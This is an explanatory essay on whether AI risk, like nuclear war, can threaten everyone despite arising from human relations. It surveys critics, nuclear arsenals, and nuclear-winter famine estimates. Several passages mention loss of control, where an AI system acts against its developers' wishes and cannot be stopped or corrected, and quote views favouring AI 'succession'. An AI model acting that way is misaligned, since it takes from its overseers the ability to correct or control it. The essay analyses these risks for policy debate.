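# Nuclear weapons and AI risk: can a danger that comes from human relations threaten everyone?

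## The comparison and the question behind it

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often bring up nuclear weapons, usually to answer the criticism that AI is dangerous only because of what people do with it and to each other. These critics say that companies use AI to make money and governments use it to gain power, so the real trouble lies in profit and rivalry, and talk of mass death or extinction is misplaced. The reply is that nuclear weapons, too, are dangerous only because of what people do with them and to each other. A warhead in a bunker doesn't destroy a city until a government mounts it on a missile, quarrels with another government and orders it fired, yet a large nuclear war could kill billions of people.

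Some critics go further than others. Blix and Glimmer (2025), in *Why We Fear AI*, build on a remark by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who suggested that most fears about AI are really fears about how capitalism will use technology against people. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, granted that some future AI system might go rogue and wipe out humanity. But they thought that a "rogue human" with AI's help would do the same kinds of harm much sooner, and that the greatest risks have always come from the people who control a technology. They also called nuclear war an imminent threat, so they cannot have meant that dangers from people are small. They disagree with those who warn of extinction mostly about urgency.

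A hazard's social origin is easy to confuse with its destructive capacity. A hazard has a social origin when it causes harm only through human decisions, institutions or conflicts. Its destructive capacity is the harm it can do once released, whatever caused the release. The critics talk mainly about origin, while the reply that cites nuclear weapons is about capacity.

### Nuclear weapons and who holds them

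A nuclear weapon draws its energy from the nuclei of atoms, while a conventional bomb draws it from chemical reactions. In a fission weapon, a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium or plutonium, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which split further nuclei. If enough material is packed closely enough together, this chain reaction grows out of control in about a millionth of a second. Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), which is hard to make. The bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945 contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, of which less than one kilogram fissioned. It had a yield of about 15 kilotons (the energy of 15,000 tonnes of TNT) and killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of the year.

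A fusion weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion as its trigger. Radiation from the trigger compresses and heats a second stage containing forms of hydrogen, whose nuclei fuse and release far more energy. The design has no practical upper limit on yield, and in 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons, or 50,000 kilotons. Most warheads now in service are much smaller than that but much larger than the Hiroshima bomb. The most common warhead on American submarines yields about 90 kilotons, six times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and a heavier one on the same submarines yields about 455 kilotons, thirty times the Hiroshima yield.

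The area a nuclear weapon destroys grows more slowly than its yield. The distance at which a blast knocks down buildings grows with the cube root of the yield, so the area grows with the two-thirds power of the yield. A warhead with six times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb therefore flattens about 3.3 times the area (6^(2/3) ≈ 3.3). Several medium warheads do more damage than one large warhead of the same total yield, which is partly why the large arsenals consist of many medium ones.

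Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. The United States and Russia own almost 86 per cent of the total. China has the third-largest arsenal, with about 620 warheads, and is adding more.

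Kristensen and Korda estimate these figures from the forces that outsiders can observe and the fissile material that each state has probably produced. This has been harder since February 2026, when New START, the last treaty that required Washington and Moscow to declare their deployed strategic forces to each other, expired without a replacement. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists has since updated, gives the same figure of 12,187. The same two researchers lead both counts, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the counts were independent.

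The world's total number of nuclear warheads peaked at more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s, according to The Standard's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*, and it is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports, however, that the number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row.

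Very few people can order a launch. In the United States the president alone decides, and advisers may object but have no legal veto. Land-based missiles can leave their silos within minutes of a valid order. The French president and the British prime minister have similar authority. In Russia the defence minister and the chief of the general staff are also thought to carry the briefcases that transmit launch orders, but outsiders do not know for certain whether the president needs their agreement. India and Pakistan give the decision to small councils. Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who believed that the weapon itself requires such arrangements, since the only responsible way to keep it is under a "rigidly hierarchical chain of command".

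As far as outsiders can tell, AI has not taken over any of these decisions. It does now contribute to the command and communication systems of nuclear forces. Kristensen and Korda assume that it is used there mainly for maintenance, training and routine monitoring, and that humans are still in charge of targeting and launch. For now, then, a deliberate nuclear war would have an almost purely social origin.

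### Frontier AI and the claim that it could kill on a global scale

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems of the day. In late 2026 these are very large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. To set these numbers, the developer has the program predict the next piece of an enormous body of text, code and images, measures the error, adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a vast number of times. Blix and Glimmer accurately describe machine learning as a set of statistical techniques that extract patterns from data, but this description is a poor guide to what the products can do. Developers then train the network on tasks whose results they can check, such as writing computer programs that must run, and connect it to other software. A user can give such a system (an "agent") a goal in plain language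 and leave it to write and run code, search the internet and operate other programs for hours.

Private companies build nearly all of these systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American developers, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the Chinese ones. According to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), firms built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. The nearest thing to fissile material is compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. Klyman and Piliero put the combined American and Chinese share at more than two-thirds of the world's supply. But the likeness ends after training, because a finished model is a file that anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run if its developer publishes it. Many models one generation behind the frontier were already free to download when Klyman and Piliero wrote,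 so AI has no counterpart to the short list of people who can order a nuclear launch.

The companies say openly that they want to go much further. The goal in OpenAI's charter is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which the industry calls artificial general intelligence. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball cites a July 2026 warning from leading technologists that AI companies "could be close to automating AI research". If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, capabilities might grow faster than anyone could test them.

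On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described to the United Nations Security Council two ways AI could kill people in very large numbers. According to Yeni Safak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, he warned that AI could enable terrorists to create biological weapons, and that its capabilities could grow faster than its developers' ability to control them.

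The biological route has a social origin, as a missile strike does, because somebody has to want a plague. AI would reduce the skill he needs to start one. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it, fits the comparison less well. People would still have built the system and given it power, quite possibly because they were racing each other, but no person would have to choose the killing. Much of the public argument is about loss of control, and Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, considers that focus a mistake. He argues that the basic danger is the power that artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would confer, and how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to create. In his view, many people have wrongly dismissed the whole risk because they find a rogue machine implausible.

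The evidence for the two dangers differs greatly. Physicists know what a warhead does because governments have set off more than 2,000 in tests and two were dropped on cities in war. Klyman and Piliero list among the peculiarities of AI that it "has not yet caused mass deaths". The case for its destructive capacity rests on tests of present systems, extrapolation, and expert opinion. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, a figure that Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* repeats. This is one well-informed man's estimate, and nobody has a way to measure the probability.

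### Global catastrophe and existential risk

Hinton's estimate is about everyone dying, but a disaster can do great harm without killing everyone. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, for instance a tenth or more, but not necessarily everyone. A tenth of the people now alive is over 800 million, roughly ten times the death toll of the Second World War. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

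Public figures often confuse existential catastrophes with global ones. Blix and Glimmer quote Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who defined existential risk as "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed", which describes a global catastrophe at most. People can also make the opposite mistake, because an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. According to The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Security Council that AI could go very badly in two ways, through loss of control or through the concentration of power in a few hands. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived it.

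A large nuclear war would very probably be a global catastrophe, through blast, fire, fallout and the famine that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked enough sunlight (nuclear winter). Whether it could kill everyone is much less certain. People already disagreed about the danger when the weapons were new, according to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*. Leading scientists wanted international control of atomic energy or even a world government, President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it.

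Nuclear weapons come close to refuting the claim that a danger arising from relations between people cannot kill hundreds of millions. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that such a danger cannot cause human extinction, because it is disputed whether nuclear war could do so.

### How the comparison became common

People compared AI to nuclear weapons before today's AI systems existed. According to RIA Novosti's *Илон Маск заявил, что ИИ может быть опаснее ядерного оружия* (2026), Elon Musk recalled in September 2026 warning twelve years earlier that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander used the history of the bomb to argue against Ted Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018).

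The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons became common in 2023. In May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of three of the largest AI companies. The statement is about priorities and does not address whether or how AI resembles a nuclear weapon, and it uses the word "extinction" only for AI.

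Proposals modelled on nuclear institutions appeared in the same period. Klyman and Piliero recall that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and that Altman suggested a counterpart to the American regulator of nuclear power plants. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, objects that equating AI with a nuclear attack risks reviving the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. By contrast, Kluth (2026), in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, recommends Cold War thinking about the bomb as a guide.

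Governments were openly divided over the warnings by the time the Security Council met in September 2026. Altman told the council that rival countries had come together before when faced with a powerful new technology, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. This sounds like an allusion to nuclear arms control. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that the British foreign secretary said the executives were right, while the White House science adviser rejected any new structure of global governance.

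Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, spoke at the same meeting. Yeni Safak quotes him as saying that the race between AI companies is "the product of choices" and that it "threatens every nation". He evidently saw no conflict between the two statements, but a critic who thinks that a danger's social origin limits its reach would have to show one. The first question is therefore whether the social origin of a danger limits how many people it can kill. If the nuclear case shows that it does not, the second is whether AI has, or will acquire, the capacity to destroy on that scale.

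## The argument that a social danger cannot be an existential one

Most writers who think AI's dangers come from human relations say that the public worries about the wrong thing, without claiming that these dangers cannot kill billions of people. A reader can agree that the public's worry is misplaced and still expect a catastrophe, so it matters which writer makes which claim.

### What the critics claim

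In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), Ted Chiang discussed Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang argued that technology companies already behave like this, pursuing growth and ignoring its effects on everyone else. He thought their founders imagine superintelligence as a ruthless company because ruthless companies are what they know. He can't have thought that dangers from companies are mild, since in *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?* (2023) he proposed his own doomsday scenario, in which corporations use AI to ruin the environment and the working class for the sake of their shareholders.

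Chiang's doubts about runaway machines rest on a separate argument about technology. In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), he argued that nobody has shown how an intelligent program would design a more intelligent one, and that technical progress comes from large numbers of people building on each other's work. Whether this argument is right does not depend on whether the economy is capitalist.

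Blix and Glimmer describe how the pursuit of profit could come to look like the will of a machine. A chief executive who makes less profit than shareholders expect loses the job, and a company that makes less than its rivals loses its market. People make every decision, but nobody at the top is free to stop pursuing profit. Blix and Glimmer write that an oil well can extract oil as technology, but must extract it as capital. When a program begins to produce fluent language, people imagine a mind behind the words and give it the only inhuman will they have known, the drive for profit. Blix and Glimmer therefore suspect that speculation about superintelligence is often really about "AI models as capital".

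This explains a fear, but people can fear a real danger for bad reasons. Someone who grew up with a violent father may be too quick to fear a neighbour who is in fact violent. Blix and Glimmer also give evidence against any limit on how severe a social danger can be. In their account, the drive for profit keeps the oil flowing, and the warming that results threatens the living systems that people need to survive. They say that nobody seems to be choosing doom, yet humanity has somehow lost the power not to change the climate.

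The political scientist Henry Farrell and his co-authors object mainly to the picture of AI as an agent. Their paper *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to markets. A price compresses what thousands of producers and buyers know into one number, and a language model compresses a vast amount of human writing into a form people can query. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. They think that talk of superintelligent agents distracts from questions such as who will gain and who will lose.

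They said that the comparison with print, markets and bureaucracies, which helped to transform the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, "increases rather than decreases" the potential impact of AI. They also granted that an artificial system could in principle become an agent one day. Their claim that large models are no more agents than a library catalogue is harder to defend now that developers build agents out of these models.

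Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi developed the idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They define a social technology as a systematic means of reorganising relations among people, and they say they aren't trying to predict the future. They want to move debate from whether AI will transform the human condition to what it is doing to existing institutions, especially bureaucracies. One of their examples of a bureaucracy going wrong is Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. In *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), Farrell likens markets and bureaucracies to the monstrous servants in H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, who rebelled against their masters.

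In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to arguing that AI's harms will be limited because their causes are social. They compare AI to electricity, expecting it to matter a great deal but take decades to spread through the economy, and they think people can keep control of it. They chiefly expect harms such as inequality, job losses, surveillance and the decline of the free press, which arise when people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests. They describe this concern as "simply about the current path of capitalism", and they think such risks are extremely serious but "unlikely to be existential".

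That sentence is a judgement about a particular list of harms, although it looks like the inference when read alone. Few people would expect biased software or a weaker press to kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, but they treat nuclear war as a real risk. They also concede that a company powerful enough to run almost every consumer device might, through an accident, "take down civilization with it", and they regard the concentration of power as the bigger problem in that case. So they accept that at least one danger with a social origin could be enormous.

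Their reasons for doubting an AI catastrophe concern how quickly AI is adopted and whether people can control it. They collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as who will commit a crime or mistreat a child, and found that most rely on statistical methods that are decades old. They infer that organisations adopt new methods slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They also argue that a machine that followed instructions too literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone gave it a major one. If these arguments are right, they make a catastrophe less likely whatever its cause.

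### The missing premise

None of these writers defends the whole inference, then, although it is common in ordinary argument about AI. Written out, it has four lines:

1. AI harms people only through human decisions, institutions or conflicts.
2. A danger that harms people only in this way cannot kill a large share of humanity.
3. Therefore AI cannot kill a large share of humanity.
4. Therefore talk of mass death or extinction is misplaced.

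People who make this argument usually state the first premise and the conclusion but leave out the second premise, perhaps because it looks doubtful once written down. The conclusion doesn't follow without it. The first premise is also open to dispute, since an AI system might act against its makers' wishes, but the argument fails even if that premise is true.

The second line seems plausible when people confuse four questions: what causes a hazard, how much harm it can do, how likely it is, and what would remedy it. The Chinese famine shows how much the answers can differ. Its cause was social, because officials' careers depended on reporting good harvests. Its severity depended on how much grain the state could take and how many people had nothing else to eat. A weaker state with equally dishonest officials would have taken less grain, and fewer people would have died. The likelihood of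 the famine depended on whether anyone could safely tell the truth. The remedy didn't have to be social, since imported grain feeds people whatever the cause of their hunger.

Knowing the cause of a danger helps people judge how likely it is and how to reduce it. Someone who traces AI's dangers to the profit motive has learned where to look for the next accident and which laws might prevent it, but little about how many people it could kill. When a human cause does affect severity, it often makes the harm worse, because an enemy, unlike an earthquake, may deliberately target crowded cities.

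### What the nuclear case refutes

A large nuclear war would have a social origin and could kill billions of people. If so, the second line is false, and the third no longer follows from the first. Nobody has ever fought such a war, so the counterexample depends on what the weapons could do. That is enough to refute the claim that social dangers *cannot* kill billions of people, but not the claim that they cannot cause extinction.

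A more cautious critic might say only that dangers from human relations *usually* stay limited. One exception, nuclear weapons, doesn't refute that. But to show that AI is one of the usual cases, the critic needs evidence about what AI can do. It isn't enough that people are behind the danger, because people are behind the nuclear danger too.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom shows why the exception exists with a thought experiment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make, so that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. People in this imaginary history have the same quarrels and characters as in the real one. In any large population, a few people want to kill as many others as they can, and here each of them can destroy a city. Only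 the physics differs between the two histories, so it must account for the difference in the number of deaths.

Yet Bostrom's disasters depend on people as well as physics. They come from combining a technology with an ordinary human situation, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". It has three features: states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, the world has no reliable way to solve problems that require all states to cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves this condition. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over ten years. Harm on that scale would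 be a global catastrophe, but not necessarily an existential one.

Some of Bostrom's cases don't require a murderer. In one, each of two powerful states has reason to strike first because it could destroy the other and escape retaliation. In another, very many people each do a little damage for a small benefit, as when they burn fuel, and the total damage is ruinous. The people in these cases behave much as people always have, but a new technology has changed the consequences.

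Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that a social explanation does not make the technology unimportant. Many scholars of his time held that the social or economic system around a machine matters, not the machine itself. Winner thought this a healthy answer to people who believe that machines drive history, but he pointed out that, taken literally, it implies that technical things do not matter at all. His example was a mechanical tomato harvester that researchers at the University of California developed. It cost so much that only large farms could use it profitably, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. The machine favoured people who already had land and money, though Winner did not think that anyone had plotted against the small growers.

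Society could have arranged tomato farming differently, but Winner put the atom bomb among the technologies that require a particular kind of politics. In his view, it needs a rigid chain of command however democratic the state that owns it. So even Winner, who looked hard for politics in technology, thought the bomb's politics came from its destructive power. Blix and Glimmer accept the general principle, and they want people to ask both what AI can do as a tool and how the pursuit of profit shapes its use.

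Much of the critics' position is compatible with the nuclear case. The case shows nothing about how destructive AI could be. It also doesn't show that an AI catastrophe is likely, because for eighty years states have kept weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people and have not fought a nuclear war. Nor does it settle how to prevent a catastrophe. People who agreed about the power of the bomb disagreed about whether to reduce the number of warheads or to improve relations between the governments that owned them. A disaster of Bostrom's kind needs both a technology and a human situation, so working on either could prevent it.

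Priorities are a separate matter. A government with a limited budget may reasonably prioritize a current harm over a larger one that may never happen. Its choice should depend on how likely the larger harm is and what prevention would cost. Farrell and colleagues' complaint about distraction is about priorities, and the existence of nuclear weapons doesn't refute it.

### Whether the wish to survive would prevent disaster

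A critic can strengthen the argument by replacing its second line with the claim that people will restrain any social danger that threatens them all. The reasoning is that people want to survive, and they can stop a social danger because it depends at every step on what they do, whereas they cannot stop a volcano from erupting. This version at least explains why a danger's social origin should matter.

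But the new argument is a prediction that a catastrophe won't happen, and it no longer implies that the catastrophe would be small. It also undermines the critic's conclusion that talk of mass death is misplaced. People can only restrain a danger they have recognised, so if they survive by restraining one that could kill them all, such talk is part of how they survive.

The bigger difficulty is that each person wants to survive, while restraint has to come from the whole group. Suppose that each of a hundred companies can take a shortcut that earns it one unit of profit but adds 0.1 per cent to the chance of a disaster that would ruin all of them, a loss of 500 units each. A company that takes the shortcut gains 1 unit and loses an average of 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 units through the added risk, for a net gain of 0.5. If all hundred companies take it, the chance of disaster rises to about 9.5 per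 cent (1 − 0.999^100), and each company loses about 48 units on average while gaining only 1. More generally, if there are *N* companies, the gain is *b*, the added risk is *p* and the loss is *L*, the shortcut benefits each company that takes it but leaves them all worse off if they all do so whenever *pL* < *b* < *NpL*, as long as the combined risk *Np* is small.

The numbers are invented, but every company in the example wants to survive and none has miscalculated. Blix and Glimmer describe the same trap when they quote the standard excuse for doing something harmful at work: "If we don't do it, someone else will." The chief executive in their example may care about the climate as much as anyone, but the shareholders will replace him if he acts on that concern. So critics who hold this view of capitalism have weak grounds for relying on the wish to survive.

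Narayanan and Kapoor give the best reason to think that people can escape such traps. Companies in the American steamboat, mining and meatpacking industries cut corners on safety while other people bore the costs. The race to cut corners ended once regulation made the companies bear those costs. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and did well, while its more reckless competitor, Cruise, lost its licence. They also use the pattern to argue that accidents with civilian AI should be compared to nuclear power. A reactor accident mostly harms the country that built the reactor, so the public in many countries turned against reactors, and no arms race in nuclear power developed.

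This argument seems right about harms that fall on or near whoever causes them. It is much less reassuring about a worldwide disaster, in which whoever causes it suffers no more than anyone else, as in the example of the hundred companies. It also assumes a regulator with authority over all the competitors, which American steamboat owners had but rival states lack. How much the fear of destruction restrains states in practice is disputed, and some historians attribute the absence of nuclear war since 1945 in large part to luck.

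Even the premise that people want humanity to survive has exceptions, including some people with influence over AI. The journalist Garrison Lovely opens Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) with two of them. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding it for success), has said that AI could displace people from existence and that "we should not resist succession". Neither was proposing to kill anyone, and their view may well be rare. But the argument from survival depends on the people in charge of a danger caring whether everyone else survives it.

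Lovely, writing in the socialist magazine Jacobin, worries that some of the richest men in the world may be deciding the fate of humanity. Chiang or Blix and Glimmer could share this worry, and Lovely treats it as a reason to take extinction seriously. The left-wing case for doing so can start from the critics' own first premise, that competition for profit prevents companies from stopping. If that is true, competition will also prevent them from stopping when their product becomes dangerous, so anyone who accepts Blix and Glimmer's explanation of why oil companies keep drilling has some reason to expect AI companies to continue too. And if a few owners make the decision, nearly everyone who might die has no say in it.

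### How to treat a danger that may not exist

If the social origin of AI's dangers doesn't limit their severity, critics and alarmists are left to disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress in AI, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that they had looked at the most cautious users of AI, such as hospitals that spend months approving a new tool, when the boldest users set the pace of adoption. It cited a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. The figure shows that individuals adopt AI quickly, but not that they hand over decisions to it, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to happen slowly.

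Slow adoption offers little protection against deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to persuade an organisation to change how it works. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They think the danger from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. They, too, propose remedies that don't match the cause. These are mostly practical measures that would work whoever the attacker was and whatever he wanted, such as repairing weak software in hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic biological material.

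The sharpest disagreement is about what Narayanan and Kapoor call speculative risks, where nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled whether it would. They put a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that acts against the intentions of its developer or user) in the same category. They say nuclear war is different because uncertainty about it comes mainly from the unpredictability of the future, and more research won't remove it.

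The AI Futures Project objected that forecasters can't agree about nuclear war either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 per cent or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The Project concluded that the nuclear and AI cases differ mostly in degree. But these figures show only that nobody can measure the chance of nuclear war, not that it might be zero. With thousands of warheads ready for use, it plainly isn't zero. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction still holds, because it remains an open question whether a catastrophe from misaligned AI is possible at all.

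But the AI Futures Project has the better argument about what a government should do about a speculative risk. It recalls that in early March 2020 some commentators thought a coronavirus pandemic unlikely because it depended on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as fast outside China as within it. Uncertainty about whether a risk is zero doesn't justify acting as though it were. Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite recommend that, since they want governments to fund research on AI's risks and stay ready to change course. But they oppose most restrictions on who may build or release powerful AI, and such restrictions may be hard to introduce by the time the research has produced an answer.

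Nuclear weapons were once a speculative risk in this sense. In January 1939, physicists had just learned that uranium nuclei could split, and they did not know whether a chain reaction was possible. Research settled the question, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to do for AI, and the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945.

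## How a human conflict could kill billions

Most deaths in a large nuclear war would probably be from hunger, in countries that no missile hit. Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who helped to develop the theory of nuclear winter, gives rough estimates in a lecture summary, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). Explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people. Fallout might kill a tenth as many as the explosions, while environmental change and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many as the explosions. Scientists can calculate deaths from explosions fairly well, but deaths from hunger are harder to estimate because they depend on a long chain of causes. Scientists disagree most strongly about how much soot from burning cities would rise above the weather.

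### Blast, fire and fallout

When a nuclear weapon explodes in the air, about half of its energy becomes blast, a third becomes heat, and the rest becomes radiation. The heat travels at the speed of light and ignites paper, curtains and clothing kilometres away. The blast wave arrives seconds later. It blows out some of these fires, but can also start new ones by breaking gas pipes and leaving smouldering rubble. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, scientists don't yet understand well how the blast affects the fires.

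In clear air, the heat reaching a given spot is proportional to *Y*/*r*², where *Y* is the yield and *r* is the distance from the explosion. The area a weapon can set on fire therefore grows in proportion to its yield, while the area it flattens grows only with the two-thirds power of the yield. A 100-kiloton weapon has 6.7 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. It flattens about 3.5 times the area but can set fire to almost 6.7 times as much, although haze and hills can protect some of that area.

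The most dangerous fallout comes from weapons that explode on or near the ground. The fireball sucks up soil and debris, which come down as radioactive dust, much of it within a day. The radiation weakens roughly tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after 49 hours it is about a hundredth as strong as after one hour. People who can stay under thick cover for the first few days avoid most of the radiation.

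The attacker's choice of target affects how people die. To destroy a missile in a reinforced silo, an attacker has to explode a weapon at or near ground level, which causes heavy fallout but burns little if the silo stands among wheat fields. To destroy a city, an attacker would probably explode the weapon high above it, which spreads the blast and heat over a wider area and causes far more fire but much less fallout nearby.

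### From burning cities to a colder planet

Many fires can merge into a firestorm, in which hot air rises so fast that it draws in wind from every side and the whole area burns at once. The bombing of Hiroshima caused a firestorm, but the bombing of Nagasaki did not. Firestorms can affect the rest of the world because they can lift smoke into the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but there is no rain in the stratosphere, so soot can stay there for years.

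Soot can also rise on its own, because it is black and absorbs sunlight, which warms the air around it and lifts it higher. In 2017, smoke from wildfires in British Columbia rose this way from about 12 to 23 kilometres in two months. This shows the mechanism is real, although those fires put only about 0.3 million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere.

Soot in the upper atmosphere blocks some of the sun's light. The land cools within weeks, the oceans more slowly, and less water evaporates, so less rain falls. *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (Coupe et al., 2019) simulated a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In the simulation, temperatures over much of the northern hemisphere stayed below freezing in summer. An older and cruder climate model gave similar results, but both simulations began with the soot already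 in the air, so their agreement doesn't show that a war would put it there.

A ceasefire on the second day would save the cities that were still standing, but nobody could remove the soot that had risen from those already burned. The soot would cool neutral countries as well as those at war. Although the war would have an entirely social origin, the cooling would continue for several years whatever people then did to each other.

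### From failed harvests to famine

The best-known attempt to calculate the resulting deaths is a study led by Lili Xia of Rutgers University and published in *Nature Food* in August 2022. Her co-authors included Toon and the climate scientist Alan Robock. The study covered five possible wars between India and Pakistan, which would put between 5 and 47 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and one between the United States and Russia and their allies, which would put 150 million tonnes there.

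For each war, they used a climate model to simulate sunlight, temperature and rain. They put the results into a model of four crops (maize, rice, soybeans and wheat) and a model of sea fishing. From these they estimated how many calories each country could produce in the second year after the war, when its stored food would be gone.

For their main estimate, Xia and her colleagues assumed that all international food trade stops, that farmers keep planting the same crops in the same places, and that half the grain now fed to livestock goes to people. They also assumed that each country provides 1,911 kilocalories a day, the least they thought a person could survive on, to as many people as it can, and that everyone else starves. If a country can supply *E* kilocalories per person per day, with *E* below 1,911, the share of its people who starve is 1 − *E*/1,911. A country with 1,200 kilocalories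 per person per day would lose about 37 per cent of its population.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Number of weapons | Yield of each (kilotons) | Deaths from explosions (millions) | Deaths from hunger by the end of year two (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 | 255 |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 | 926 |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 | 2,512 |
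| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 | 5,341 |

Rutgers' *Even a nuclear conflict between new nuclear states would decimate crop production* leads with the largest figure, that a full-scale war would starve more than 5 billion people. *New Nuclear Famine Report Outlines the Catastrophic Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (2022), from the American campaign group Physicians for Social Responsibility, emphasises the smaller wars, which it says would kill between 250 million and 2.5 billion people with 3 per cent of the world's weapons. The upper end of that range assumes 500 weapons, but India and Pakistan together own fewer than 400. The full-scale war is also larger than one would expect today, because it uses 4,400 warheads and all nine nuclear states together now have 4,012 deployed.

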